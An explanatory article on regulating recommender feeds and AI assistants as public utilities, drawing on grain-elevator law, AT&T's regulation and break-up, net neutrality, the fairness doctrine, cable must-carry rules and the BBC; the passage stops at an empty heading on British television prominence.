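# Regulating recommender systems and AI assistants as public utilities: proposals, precedents and objections

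## What public utility regulation is and what recommenders do

A public utility is a business, usually private, that the law requires to serve the public on fair terms because people depend on it and competition does not protect them well enough. Examples include electricity, water and telephone companies. Since the late 2010s, some legal scholars, politicians and officials have argued that similar duties should apply to two newer kinds of business. One runs recommender systems, the software that selects and orders the posts, videos, products or links each user sees on services such as Facebook, YouTube or X. The other runs AI assistants and AI search services such as ChatGPT. These services are AI mediation platforms, which compose their own answers from sources and so stand between the user and those sources.

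The proposals borrow from law developed for grain storage, freight and telephone service. How much of that law applies to feeds and assistants depends on what they do with other people's material.

### Grain elevators and the public interest

In the 1870s much of the American West's grain travelled east through Chicago, where steam-powered warehouses called elevators lifted it out of railway cars, stored it and loaded it onto lake vessels. According to the facts the U.S. Supreme Court accepted in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), nine firms controlled the city's fourteen elevators, and every January the operators published storage rates they had agreed among themselves. In 1871 the Illinois legislature capped the charge at two cents a bushel for the first thirty days and required operators in large cities to take out a licence, publish their prices and charge every customer alike. The state's 1870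 constitution already required warehouses to post weekly sworn statements of the grain they held and to let the grain's owners inspect the records on it. Railways had to deliver to any elevator their tracks could reach.

Munn & Scott had built their elevator in 1862 with their own money. They operated without a licence and charged more than the cap, and a local court fined them $100. Their main constitutional argument was that the statute deprived them of property without due process of law. They lost by seven votes to two. An Oxford University Press case summary gives the date as 1 March 1877.

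Chief Justice Waite based the majority opinion on a two-century-old English treatise by Lord Chief Justice Hale. In Hale's example, a man who sets up a wharf for his own advantage may charge whatever his customers agree to pay. But if it is the only wharf in a new port, everyone has to land goods there, and he must keep his charges reasonable because his property has become "affected with a public interest". Waite thought the same principle applied to the grain elevators, because the grain of seven or eight states had to pass through them, the nine firms that ran them could amount to a "virtual" monopoly, and they took a toll on every bushel.

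Munn & Scott also made arguments that any new industry might make. They objected that they had built their warehouses before the rules existed, and Waite answered that owners had always held such property subject to possible regulation. Nobody could find a precedent for this exact statute, but Waite thought a legislature could extend an old principle to a business that was itself new and had grown quickly. If legislators abused the power, voters could remedy it at the polls. Justice Field, in dissent, called the majority's principle "subversive of the rights of private property", and the test was indeed loose. Waite had written that property takes on a public interest when its use is "of public consequence" and affects the community at large, and it is hard to name a large business that would fail that test.

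The U.S. Supreme Court drew roughly that conclusion in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934). It held that businesses "affected with a public interest" are not a closed class, and that a state with an adequate reason may regulate prices outside utilities and monopolies too. The phrase therefore no longer identifies a special group of companies. Both cases concerned property. Nobody in *Munn* raised freedom of speech, but running a feed, unlike running a grain elevator, is arguably a form of speech.

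### What brings a business in, and what it then owes

Because the constitutional phrase barely distinguishes utilities from other businesses, scholars look at the economics of the business. In *AI as a Public Utility*, the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman (2026) compares the test to a family resemblance and says it was never a checklist. Utilities tend to be inputs, because people want electricity or a railway for the sake of something else. They tend to sell services, which customers cannot resell, so the provider has power over each of them. Something also usually weakens competition. The cause may be natural monopoly, where one firm or a few can serve all demand most efficiently, as with water pipes; network effects, where a service becomes more valuable as more people join; or high switching costs, which keep customers in place even when rivals exist. Some services also work only if competing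 providers connect with each other, as post offices do across borders.

Lawmakers have applied this reasoning well beyond water and electricity. Sitaraman's historical examples include banks, insurers, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths who shod horses, so the fact that a social network looks nothing like a waterworks is a weak objection. Social networks clearly have network effects, and a user who leaves one also leaves contacts behind. It is harder to argue that they are natural monopolies, because several very large feeds coexist.

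*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes the duties that usually follow. A utility must serve all comers, with limited exceptions, and treat them alike in price and service. Regulators have often made companies file their prices publicly, in documents called tariffs, so that anyone could spot a departure from them. Prices must be reasonable, and sometimes a regulator sets them directly. Telephone companies had to interconnect, so that a customer of one could call a customer of another, and later had to let people keep their numbers when they switched. Some utilities may not enter certain other lines of business. The Hepburn Act of 1906, for example, barred American railways, with one exception, from carrying commodities for companies in which they held a stake. A utility may also have to open its books, as in Illinois.

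These duties depend on each other. A company that must admit everyone but may charge what it likes can still shut out a customer with a prohibitive price. The duties also differ in how hard they are to enforce. A regulator can easily find out whether a railway owns a coal company, but not whether it quietly gives one shipper better service than another. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that to detect such favoritism, the regulator must monitor or audit the company's conduct, or wait for complaints from businesses that may be afraid to complain about a company they depend on. Most of the duties proposed for feeds are hard to enforce in this same way.

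Antitrust law pursues some of the same ends through lawsuits. An agency or a rival sues after a firm has restrained trade or abused a monopoly, and courts decide case by case. Utility rules apply in advance to every firm in the industry, and no one has to prove wrongdoing first. Antitrust most resembles utility regulation in the essential facilities doctrine, under which the owner of an input that rivals cannot do without may have to share it. A plaintiff must show that a monopolist controls the facility, that a competitor could not feasibly duplicate it, that the monopolist refused access, and that granting access was feasible. American judges have been sceptical of the doctrine. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court said that it had never recognised the doctrine and saw no need to adopt or reject it. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer rules made in advance for reasons like this,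 though they grant that such rules can have unwanted effects, such as making it harder for new firms to enter.

Utility regulation is also distinct from public ownership. Munn & Scott kept their elevator and its profits, and Waite noted that they could escape the rules by leaving the business. Common carriage is one tool within utility regulation. A common carrier offers to carry goods or messages for anyone and must do so without unjust discrimination. A politician who calls a social network a common carrier is asking for it to have that duty, but may not want price control, interconnection or separation of business lines.

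### How a feed orders posts

A railway can carry every crate on the platform, but a feed has to put some posts ahead of others. *Utilities for Democracy* (Simons and Ghosh, 2020) reports that a typical Facebook user has several thousand stories that could appear at any moment, and that hundreds of machine learning models make predictions about them, such as the probability that the user will click on, like or share a given post. The company then combines these predictions to rank the stories.

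The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained the arithmetic in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023), after Twitter, now X, had published its formula. The system multiplies the predicted probability of each action by a weight, adds up the results, and puts posts with higher totals higher in the feed:

$$\text{score} = \sum_a w_a \cdot P(a)$$

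Here $P(a)$ is the predicted probability that this user will take action $a$, and $w_a$ is the weight on that action. The models learn the probabilities from past behaviour, while people at the company choose the weights.

Suppose two posts could go at the top of a user's feed. The first is a celebrity quiz, which the user is fairly likely to click on but very unlikely to share. The second is a notice that the city plans to close a school. Fewer people click on notices like this, but more people share them.

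| | Probability of a click | Probability of a share | Score if a click weighs 1 and a share 1 | Score if a click weighs 1 and a share 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity quiz | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| School notice | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.48 |

The quiz ranks first when the weights are equal, and the school notice ranks first when shares have a weight of 10. The two tie at 0.24 each when shares have a weight of 4. Someone at the company has changed only the weight on shares; the posts, the user and the predictions are the same.

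Real systems have more terms but the same structure, and X gives this sum in its own documentation. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code that X published in August 2026, counts about sixty predicted actions. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20, and reporting the post −234. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a single viewer will take the action, not the number of people who have taken it, so one report does not cancel 468 likes. Reports are rare, so their predicted probability is tiny and needs a large weight to affect the score. The system then multiplies the score by 0.75 if the post is from an account the viewer does not follow, and by 0.625 if it is a second post by the same author.

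No setting of these numbers is neutral. In the example, even equal weights put the quiz on top. Showing the newest posts first would favour whoever posts most often. Simons and Ghosh argue that every design choice advantages some people and disadvantages others. Position matters a great deal. They cite a study in which the first search result drew 33% of the traffic and the second 18%.

A duty of "equal treatment" therefore needs a definition before anyone can obey it. If it means running every post through the same formula, both columns of the table comply. Twitter's 2023 practice of multiplying the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four also complied, on a generous reading, since anyone could pay. If it means a company may not boost its own products over those of its rivals, the duty is narrower and much easier to test. If it means equal exposure for opposing political views,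 someone must sort posts by view and decide how many views there are.

"The same price for the same service" had a settled meaning for grain in Illinois because inspectors graded it and a receipt entitled its holder to any grain of like kind. The rule is harder to apply to recommenders because posts have no public grade. The closest equivalent is the company's own prediction of what users will do.

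Julie Cohen describes a more general version of this difficulty in *Public Utility for What?* (2026). She argues that the utility model deals well with access to infrastructure but badly with how the infrastructure is built and what goes into it. Electricity regulators, for example, long concentrated on supply and price and largely let companies choose between coal and wind. Cohen is writing about the data that developers use to train AI, but her criticism seems to fit feeds at least as well, since almost anyone can already post on a large network and people mostly argue about the order in which posts appear.

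### When the service writes the answer

It is harder to ask how content is ordered in an AI assistant than in a feed. A feed shows each post whole, under its author's name, and a user who scrolls far enough can often find the low-ranked ones. An assistant returns a single text. If it searches the web first, it contains a recommender, because a ranking step picks the pages it will draw on. The model then merges, shortens or drops what those pages contain. The assistant may name a few of its sources, but it may name none when it answers from what the model learned in training.

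An AI assistant gives one answer instead of a ranked list, so a publisher it leaves out has no rank to complain about. A publisher whose work it uses may still lose the reader, who has no further reason to visit. Assistants can also make errors that a ranked list of links does not. Cohen describes how models sometimes invent information and present it as fact, so a newspaper could find its name attached to a claim it never printed. Fair treatment of sources might then mean an equal chance of being retrieved, of being named, or of being summarised correctly, and a service could do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The old duty to carry everyone's message has no obvious counterpart, since one answer cannot include them all. These problems already matter a great deal in practice. Cohen cites a survey in which more than half of American adults reported using generative AI, and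 notes that people increasingly turn to it for health information and current events.

### Secrets and audits

To judge whether a ranking is fair under any of these definitions, an outsider needs to know something about the weights, the models and the data. Companies often reply that these are trade secrets. Under Article 2(1) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), information is a trade secret only if it meets all of the following conditions:

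- it is secret, in the sense that people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it;
- it has commercial value because it is secret;
- the person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Ranking weights could well qualify as trade secrets while a company guards them, but they can hardly meet the definition's first condition once the company has published them online. The definition also applies to particular information, so a company might have a good claim over its trained models and a poor one over a general description of what its feed rewards.

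Publishing the code does not settle everything either. Narayanan found that Twitter's 2023 code revealed rather little because it left out both the weights and the models that produced the ranking. Twitter had not released the models, and it had to publish the weights separately because staff changed them too often. In August 2026, X went much further by including the weights and letting outsiders run the ranker, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Slashdot readers objected that nobody outside X could confirm that the company was actually running the published code.

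An audit can close that gap. Someone from outside the business examines its records, systems and conduct, tests them against stated requirements and reports the result. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online services to be audited every year by an outside firm, which the service chooses and pays. Auditors can look at material that the public never sees, which weakens the trade-secret objection. But they need a requirement precise enough to test. If the law requires fair ranking without defining "fair", an auditor may be able to confirm little more than that the company ranks posts as it has described.

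## The American telephone network as a regulated carrier

American telephone regulation imposed detailed duties on the carrier and gave regulators the power to check whether it met them. For most of the twentieth century, it applied mainly to one company, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T). AT&T headed the Bell System, which included local telephone companies, long-distance lines, a manufacturer called Western Electric and a research arm, Bell Labs. Supporters of utility rules for platforms point to the Bell System as a private communications network that had to serve everyone. Critics point out that AT&T's monopoly lasted for decades under this regulation.

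### The Kingsbury Commitment

In the early 1900s AT&T bought many independent telephone companies, and in 1909 it took control of Western Union, the main telegraph company. The Justice Department threatened antitrust action. In December 1913 an AT&T vice-president, Nathan Kingsbury, wrote to the attorney general with an offer, now known as the Kingsbury Commitment. Under it, AT&T would sell its Western Union shares, stop buying competing telephone companies without government approval, and let independents connect to its long-distance lines.

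The offer did not require Bell to connect its local customers to a rival's local customers, so a shop in a town with two systems might still need two telephones. In 1921 Congress made it easier for telephone companies to merge, and AT&T resumed buying them. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, report that by 1956 AT&T owned or controlled 98% of the country's long-distance facilities and 85% of its local ones.

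### Duties under the Communications Act

The Communications Act of 1934 created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to regulate interstate and foreign service, while the states kept most authority over local service. Title II of the Act sets out the carriers' duties, and the current wording is in *Title 47—Telecommunications* of the federal code, which the government publishes online at govinfo.

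Section 201 requires a carrier to provide service on reasonable request and to connect with other carriers if the FCC orders it to after a hearing. The carrier's charges and practices must be "just and reasonable". Section 202 forbids unjust discrimination between customers of "like" services, and undue preference for any person or place. Neither section requires identical treatment. A carrier may, for example, charge less at night than by day or set a separate rate for the press.

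Section 203 makes these duties easier to check. A carrier must file a public schedule of its charges and the practices that affect them, and it may not depart from the schedule even to give someone a discount. According to the govinfo text, it must normally give 120 days' notice of a change; until 1976 the period was 30 days. Section 204 lets the FCC suspend a new charge or practice for up to five months while it holds a hearing, at which the carrier must prove that the change is reasonable. Under section 205, the FCC can prescribe the charge or practice itself. Sections 206 to 208, also on govinfo, let customers sue for damages or complain to the FCC, which may not dismiss a complaint merely because the customer suffered no direct damage.

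A rule like section 203 would require a platform to publish its ranking weights and announce changes four months ahead. That would be awkward for a feed whose weights change as often as Twitter's did, and the notice would also help spammers prepare.

### The power to inspect

The inspection powers probably transfer better. Section 218 lets the FCC inquire into how a carrier manages its business and obtain "full and complete information" from the carrier, its parent and its sister companies. It also requires the FCC to keep up with technical developments so that the public can benefit from new inventions. In the text on govinfo, Section 219 covers annual reports, which by default must include the thirty largest holders of each class of stock and the pay of every director. Another provision there directs the FCC to examine a carrier's deals for equipment and research, which mattered because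 AT&T bought its equipment from a company it owned.

Section 220 goes furthest, allowing the FCC to prescribe the form of a carrier's accounts and records, including records of the movement of traffic. The FCC has access "at all times" to these accounts and records, and to the carrier's documents and correspondence. The carrier must justify any accounting entry the FCC questions. Since 1996 the FCC has also been able to use outside accountants, who receive the same powers. A carrier that refuses access faces a penalty of $6,000 a day, and anyone who wilfully falsifies the records can go to prison for one to three years.

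Section 220(f) forbids FCC members and staff to divulge what they learn from examining a carrier's books, unless the Commission or a court directs them to. It does not let the carrier withhold a document from them because it is secret. A platform regulator with the same power could examine ranking models, the results of internal experiments and the emails about them without disclosing any of it to the company's competitors.

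Copying the inspection powers in Section 220 would raise some difficulties. Telephone accounts are in dollars and traffic records are in calls or minutes, so inspectors know what the entries mean, whereas nobody can tell what a ranking model favours by reading its parameters. Section 220 also overrides laws against disclosing the contents of messages, and lawmakers would surely want to reconsider that override for companies that store billions of private messages.

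A power to inspect has little effect unless officials use it. The FCC investigated Bell in the 1930s and reported that the company owned or controlled 9,255 patents but was using only 4,225 of the inventions, a finding that Watzinger and colleagues cite. The FCC was less active on prices. It mostly negotiated AT&T's interstate rates informally for three decades, and did not begin its first full formal investigation of them until 1965.

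### How regulators set prices

The Act does not define a "just and reasonable" charge. Utility regulators usually worked it out from the company's costs:

$$R = O + D + T + (r \times K)$$

A regulated telephone company may collect enough revenue each year to cover its operating costs, depreciation and taxes, plus a permitted rate of return on its invested capital net of past depreciation. For example, if a company has $1 billion invested and the regulator permits a return of 8%, its return is $80 million. If it also has $300 million in operating costs, $50 million in depreciation and $70 million in taxes, it may collect $500 million. With five million customers, that is an average of $100 per customer per year.

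The company recovers its operating costs but earns no profit on them. Its profit comes from $r \times K$, the permitted rate of return times its capital, so it can earn more by owning more capital. Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962) that a firm regulated this way will use too much capital if its permitted return is higher than its cost of capital.

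Say investors would be content with 6%, and the company can handle some calls either with operators, for $10 million a year, or with a $100 million machine that lasts twenty years. Leaving taxes aside, the first year looks like this:

| | Operators | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| True cost | $10 million | $11 million (5 depreciation + 6 cost of capital) |
| What customers pay | $10 million | $13 million (5 depreciation + 8 permitted return) |
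| Profit above the cost of capital | $0 | $2 million |

The company prefers the machine even though operators are cheaper. Customers pay $3 million more, of which shareholders get $2 million and the remaining $1 million is waste. Western Electric's position made this worse, because any overcharge to its sister companies for equipment was added to their capital, $K$, and telephone customers paid a return on it.

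A regulated company has an incentive to overinvest only if its permitted return exceeds its cost of capital. If the return is below that cost, the company will invest too little. Regulators can also refuse to count wasteful investments, and a company keeps any savings it makes while prices are fixed between reviews. Tests on American electricity companies in the 1970s gave mixed results, but the FCC took the problem seriously enough to move AT&T to price caps in 1989. A cap limits the price directly and lets the company keep the gains from cutting its costs. Neither rate-of-return regulation nor price caps have an obvious use for a feed that charges its users nothing, but a company could well respond to other rules in the same way, by expanding whatever the regulator pays it for.

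### Connecting a rival's equipment

AT&T kept other companies' equipment off the network by banning, in its filed schedules, any attachment it had not supplied. The ban covered the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto the mouthpiece so that other people in the room could not overhear the caller. The FCC sided with AT&T because it found that the cup impaired call quality, but a federal appeals court overruled the FCC in 1956. The court thought that subscribers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental", and noted that a caller could get much the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece.

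AT&T read the earlier decision narrowly and went on banning most other attachments, including the Carterfone, which linked a telephone handset to a two-way radio. Thomas Carter, a Texan, sold the device to people such as oilfield workers. In 1968 the FCC decided that the ban was unreasonable and had been unlawful from the start. Customers could now attach equipment that did not harm the network.

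AT&T then required customers to connect other companies' equipment through a protective device that AT&T supplied. In the mid-1970s the FCC replaced this requirement with published technical standards and a registration system, so manufacturers could show that a telephone was safe without asking AT&T. This worked because engineers can test whether a telephone damages a line. The same approach would be a useful model for a rule that lets users plug another company's ranking software into a social network, but that software would also need access to users' data, which raises privacy questions that this kind of test can't settle.

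### Opening Bell's patents

The Justice Department had tried a different approach in 1949, when it sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. Watzinger and colleagues describe how the Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied to keep the Bell System whole. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The decree left Western Electric inside AT&T, barred the Bell System from businesses other than telecommunications and made it license its existing patents free of charge to almost anyone. These 7,820 patents were 1.3% of all US patents in force. Bell had previously charged royalties of 1–6% of a product's net sales price.

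The researchers counted how often later patents cited Bell's to see whether free licences led other companies to build on its inventions. Inventors had to cite the patents they built on even when the licence was free. The researchers matched 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents held by others that had the same year, technology class and number of early citations. Between 1949 and 1954, the two groups gained citations at almost the same rate. Bell's patents began gaining citations faster in 1955, the year after AT&T offered to license its patents. The difference disappeared around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired.

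Other companies' citations of Bell patents rose by 17% over five years. Start-ups and individual inventors cited them 32% more, and large, old companies only about 6% more. But citations did not increase in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Watzinger and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the version they published in 2020. Their explanation is that Bell's operating companies kept buying from Western Electric, so a competitor that could now use Bell's patents still had hardly anyone to sell to.

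Patent citations are an imperfect measure of innovation, partly because examiners add some of them. The overall result is still fairly convincing, given the timing and the close match before 1955. The explanation for the lack of growth in telecommunications is less certain, though it fits what Bell was doing.

The decree is a weaker precedent for disclosing trade secrets than it may seem, because AT&T gave competitors permission to use inventions they could already read about in public patents. Sharing know-how is separate from licensing patents, and both mattered for the transistor. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, found that transistor technology spread much faster after 1952, when AT&T began licensing its transistor patents and ran symposia to teach other companies about them.

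### The break-up

In 1974 the Justice Department sued again, alleging that Bell refused to connect competing long-distance companies to its local networks, refused to connect other companies' equipment, and steered its own purchases to Western Electric. The allegation about other companies' equipment came six years after *Carterfone*. AT&T settled in 1982, and on 1 January 1984 it gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional firms. These "Baby Bells" had to give every long-distance company equal access to their networks and could not manufacture equipment.

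After the breakup, the regional Bell companies no longer had a reason to favour Western Electric. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) reports that Western Electric supplied 92% of Bell's telecommunications equipment in 1982 and 58% in 1986. *Carterfone* could not have caused this drop, because it let customers choose their own telephones but left Bell to choose its own switches and cables.

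Watzinger and Schnitzer also compared patenting in technologies where Bell had been active with patenting in similar ones where it had not. After the break-up, patenting in Bell's fields rose by 19% relative to the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 31%. Bell's successors filed 24% fewer patents, but not fewer of the most important ones. Industry spending on research also rose, which makes it less likely that companies had simply begun to patent more of what they were already inventing. This evidence comes from a single break-up, at a time when digital technology was changing telephony anyway. The researchers checked for other causes but could not rule them all out with a comparison group.

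Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) notes that AT&T has since reassembled itself "in key respects" through mergers, even though Congress passed the Telecommunications Act of 1996 to encourage competition.

### Capture and slow innovation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Parts of AT&T's history fit this pattern, known as regulatory capture, well. Its president Theodore Vail had accepted regulation as a substitute for competition even before the Kingsbury letter. The FCC defended AT&T's ban on attaching a plastic cup to the telephone. While negotiating the 1956 decree, the attorney general asked AT&T to propose concessions that would cause it "no real injury", and a House subcommittee later called the decree "devoid of merit".

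But the FCC also decided *Carterfone*, and in 1969 it let MCI, a small company, build a competing line between Chicago and St. Louis. The Defense Department, which pressed for a settlement in both antitrust cases, was a customer protecting its supplier, which is not quite the kind of capture Stigler described. Capture explains some of the record, but the FCC's shortage of staff and reluctance to use its powers under the Act may explain as much. Regulating platforms would carry both risks, since a regulator would depend on a few companies for expertise and data.

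The charge that the Bell monopoly was slow to innovate is also too broad. Bell Labs produced the transistor and the solar cell while its parent was a regulated monopoly. Watzinger and colleagues think that a guaranteed return on capital helps explain why Bell cut its research so little after it lost control of its patents. The monopoly instead held back innovation by others, and regulation may have contributed to that. Watzinger and Schnitzer mention the theory that tight limits on local prices gave Bell a reason to seek profits in less regulated markets by shutting out competitors there. William Baxter, the official who ended the second case, held this view. If the theory is right, a regulator that controls one part of a platform's business has to watch the neighbouring parts especially closely, or keep the platform out of them.

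### Net neutrality and the end of federal carrier rules for broadband

Internet providers took over much of the telephone network's role, and the FCC tried to give them similar duties. Its net neutrality rules barred them from blocking lawful content or discriminating against it. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains that the FCC could adopt such rules only if broadband was a "telecommunications service", which Title II covers, and not an "information service", which it mostly does not. The FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, as an information service in 2017, and as a telecommunications service again in April 2024. Courts had upheld the 2015 and 2017 decisions because the *Chevron* doctrine required them to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

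The Supreme Court abandoned *Chevron* in June 2024, and on 2 January 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit struck down the 2024 rules. The appeals court decided for itself that broadband is an information service, because providers offer users a "capability" to reach and retrieve information from others. The ruling interpreted a statute, so Congress could reverse the result by amending that statute. A 2022 bill to make such an amendment did not pass.

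Feeds and AI assistants fit the Act's concept of a carrier even less well. The Act defines telecommunications as transmitting information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, without changing its form or content. A feed's algorithm determines who sees a post, and an assistant rewrites its sources. Imposing Title II duties on them at the federal level would almost certainly require a new law.

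No one took the broadband ruling to the Supreme Court. Free Press' *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review* (2025) announced in August that the four groups that had defended the rules in court would look for other federal and state solutions. Broadband Breakfast's *Public Interest Groups Won’t Take Net Neutrality Case to Supreme Court Now* (2025) quoted one of their lawyers as saying that the ruling conflicted with those of two other appeals courts and that the groups expected to bring the issue back in a future case.

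California, Washington and New York have their own net neutrality rules. The Congressional Research Service considers the FCC unlikely to be able to override them, because appeals courts have held that the agency cannot displace state rules in an area where it lacks authority. Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs* reported that by September 2026 a cable group was still arguing that the FCC could stop states from regulating broadband prices. Law360's *Calif. OK With Broadband Rules, But Not Net Neutrality Limits* reported that by November California had told federal officials it would accept $1.8 billion in broadband funding but did not believe it had to stop enforcing its net neutrality law in return.

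## Broadcasting duties and their extension to search and feeds in Germany

Telephone regulation did not cover the content of calls, because AT&T carried whatever its customers said. Broadcasters choose what they air, and lawmakers in many countries have regulated that choice. The United States attached conditions to broadcasters' licences, and Britain set up a publicly funded broadcaster. In 2020 Germany's states extended this kind of regulation to search engines and social media feeds, with rules on media diversity.

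### The fairness doctrine

An American radio or television station needs a licence from the FCC, because two stations using the same frequency in the same area would interfere with each other. In 1949 the FCC set out what it expected from licence holders in return, a policy that became known as the fairness doctrine. A station had to spend a reasonable amount of time on controversial issues of public importance and give contrasting views a reasonable opportunity to be heard. It did not have to give each side equal time, and it could usually choose the speakers. But if it aired an attack on someone's honesty or character while discussing a controversial issue, it had to tell that person and offer them time to reply.

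A small station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, challenged this duty. In November 1964 it aired a fifteen-minute programme in which the preacher Billy James Hargis attacked Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a critical book about Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station refused. The FCC sided with Cook, and in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969) the Supreme Court upheld the FCC without dissent.

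Justice White's argument rested on scarcity. Far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, so the government had to turn most of them away. Those who received a licence had no constitutional right to keep everyone else off their frequency, and the government could require them to share it. White put the rights of viewers and listeners before those of broadcasters.

The economist Ronald Coase had already attacked this reasoning in 1959. He pointed out that land, paper and almost everything else of value are scarce too, and that people normally ration such things by price. Frequencies seemed unusually scarce partly because the government gave them away. White's argument also fits feeds poorly, since anyone can open a social network account without taking one away from someone else. The scarce resource on a feed is space at the top of the screen, which the company itself creates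 and allocates.

The Court did not apply the same reasoning to newspapers. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), it unanimously struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from political candidates they had attacked. The law's defenders had argued that many cities had only one newspaper left. The justices answered that choosing what to print is an editor's job, and that an editor who had to print replies might avoid controversy.

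### Did the doctrine chill speech?

Broadcasters in *Red Lion* had made the same prediction about themselves. If a station sells 15 minutes to a preacher and then has to give another 15 to the person he attacked, it may well stop selling time to preachers like him. Justice White called this speculative, but said the Court could reconsider if the doctrine turned out to reduce coverage.

The FCC concluded in 1985 that the fairness doctrine discouraged broadcasters from covering controversial issues. It relied largely on broadcasters' own accounts of programmes they had dropped or avoided. These broadcasters wanted the rule abolished, so their accounts are weak evidence of how often this happened. Congress passed a bill in 1987 to write the doctrine into law, but President Reagan vetoed it, and the FCC abolished the doctrine that August. A federal appeals court upheld the FCC's decision in 1989.

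In 1997 the economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa published the best-known attempt to measure the effect. They found that news, talk and other information formats grew from about 7% of AM radio stations in 1987 to about 28% in 1995. One would expect a large increase right after the repeal if the doctrine had suppressed this kind of programme. But AM stations were also losing music listeners to FM and needed something else to air, and satellites had made it cheap to distribute a national talk show. The repeal probably contributed to the growth of talk radio, but these figures can't show how much.

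There is more direct evidence that people used the doctrine to silence opponents. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, reported in the 1970s that the Democratic Party had helped pay for Cook's work and for a campaign of complaints against right-wing stations. Bill Ruder, a former Kennedy administration official, told Friendly that the aim had been to "challenge and harass" these broadcasters until they found it too expensive to go on. The FCC rejected most of the complaints and almost never took away a licence over fairness, but a small station still had to pay a lawyer to answer each complaint.

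A fairness duty would be much harder to administer for a feed than for a broadcast station. A station's listeners all heard the same broadcast, and a regulator could review it on tape. A feed shows each user a different selection, so a company could give contrasting views equal space overall while many of its users saw only one side.

### Must-carry rules for cable

By the early 1990s about 60% of American households received television by cable. A cable operator competed with local broadcast stations for advertising and also decided whether its subscribers could see them. Congress feared that operators would drop the stations, and that free television would then decline for the other 40%. In 1992 it passed must-carry rules that required all but the smallest cable systems to set aside up to a third of their channels for local commercial stations. Separate provisions covered public stations.

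In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) the Supreme Court refused to extend *Red Lion* to cable, which does not use scarce frequencies. But it did not treat cable operators like newspapers, because a cable operator owned the only wire into most of its subscribers' homes, while a newspaper cannot stop its readers from buying another paper. The majority also thought the rules did not depend on what the stations said. It therefore applied an intermediate test, under which the government had to show that the rules served an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and did not restrict much more speech than necessary.

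The Court sent the case back for evidence, then upheld the rules by five votes to four in 1997. The burden was small, since 94.5% of the country's 11,628 cable systems had not had to drop any programming and the rest had dropped an average of 1.22 services each. Justice O'Connor, who dissented both times, thought Congress had favoured broadcasters because it liked their local news and educational programmes, which would make the rules a judgment about content.

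*Turner* is a more promising precedent for platforms than *Red Lion* because it rests on control of a bottleneck. It still doesn't transfer easily, because raising one post in a feed pushes others down, whereas a cable system with spare channels can add a station without moving another. American judges have disagreed about whether a feed is more like a cable system or a newspaper, and in 2024 a majority of the Supreme Court leaned towards the newspaper comparison.

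### The BBC and its overseers

Britain relied less on licence conditions and more on a public institution, the British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC), which has operated under a royal charter since 1927. The charter requires it to provide impartial news, support learning and reflect the whole country, among other things. Households that watch live television or the BBC's streaming service, iPlayer, pay a licence fee, which rose to £180 a year in April 2026. The fee brings in about £3.8 billion a year. A board runs the corporation, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, has supervised it since 2017. Ofcom sets quotas for programming such as news and original programmes, considers impartiality complaints after the BBC has answered them, and can fine the BBC up to £250,000.

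Britain also requires commercial broadcasters to present news with "due impartiality", a rule that somewhat resembles the fairness doctrine. The BBC also provides a service that doesn't need to maximise advertising, which no rule for private companies can guarantee. Someone who dislikes the ranking weights behind commercial feeds could use this model to argue for a publicly funded feed with different ones. Existing companies could still rank as they like, but the public feed would reach only people who chose to use it.

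Public money gives politicians leverage. Ministers choose the BBC's chair and set the licence fee, and in January 2022 the government froze the fee at £159 for two years while inflation was rising. The BBC's charter expires on 31 December 2027. The government opened its charter review with a consultation paper in December 2025 and took responses until March 2026. It asked about changing the licence fee and about advertising and subscriptions as possible sources of funding. Ministers planned to follow the consultation with a white paper of firmer proposals during 2026.

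American public broadcasting shows how far this leverage can go. Congress had funded the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which passed most of its money on to local stations, two years in advance so that politicians could not easily punish it for a programme they disliked. But Congress could still withdraw the money, and in July 2025, after President Trump had accused the public networks NPR and PBS of bias, it took back $1.1 billion already approved for the next two years. The corporation announced within days that it would close.

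### Prominence on British televisions

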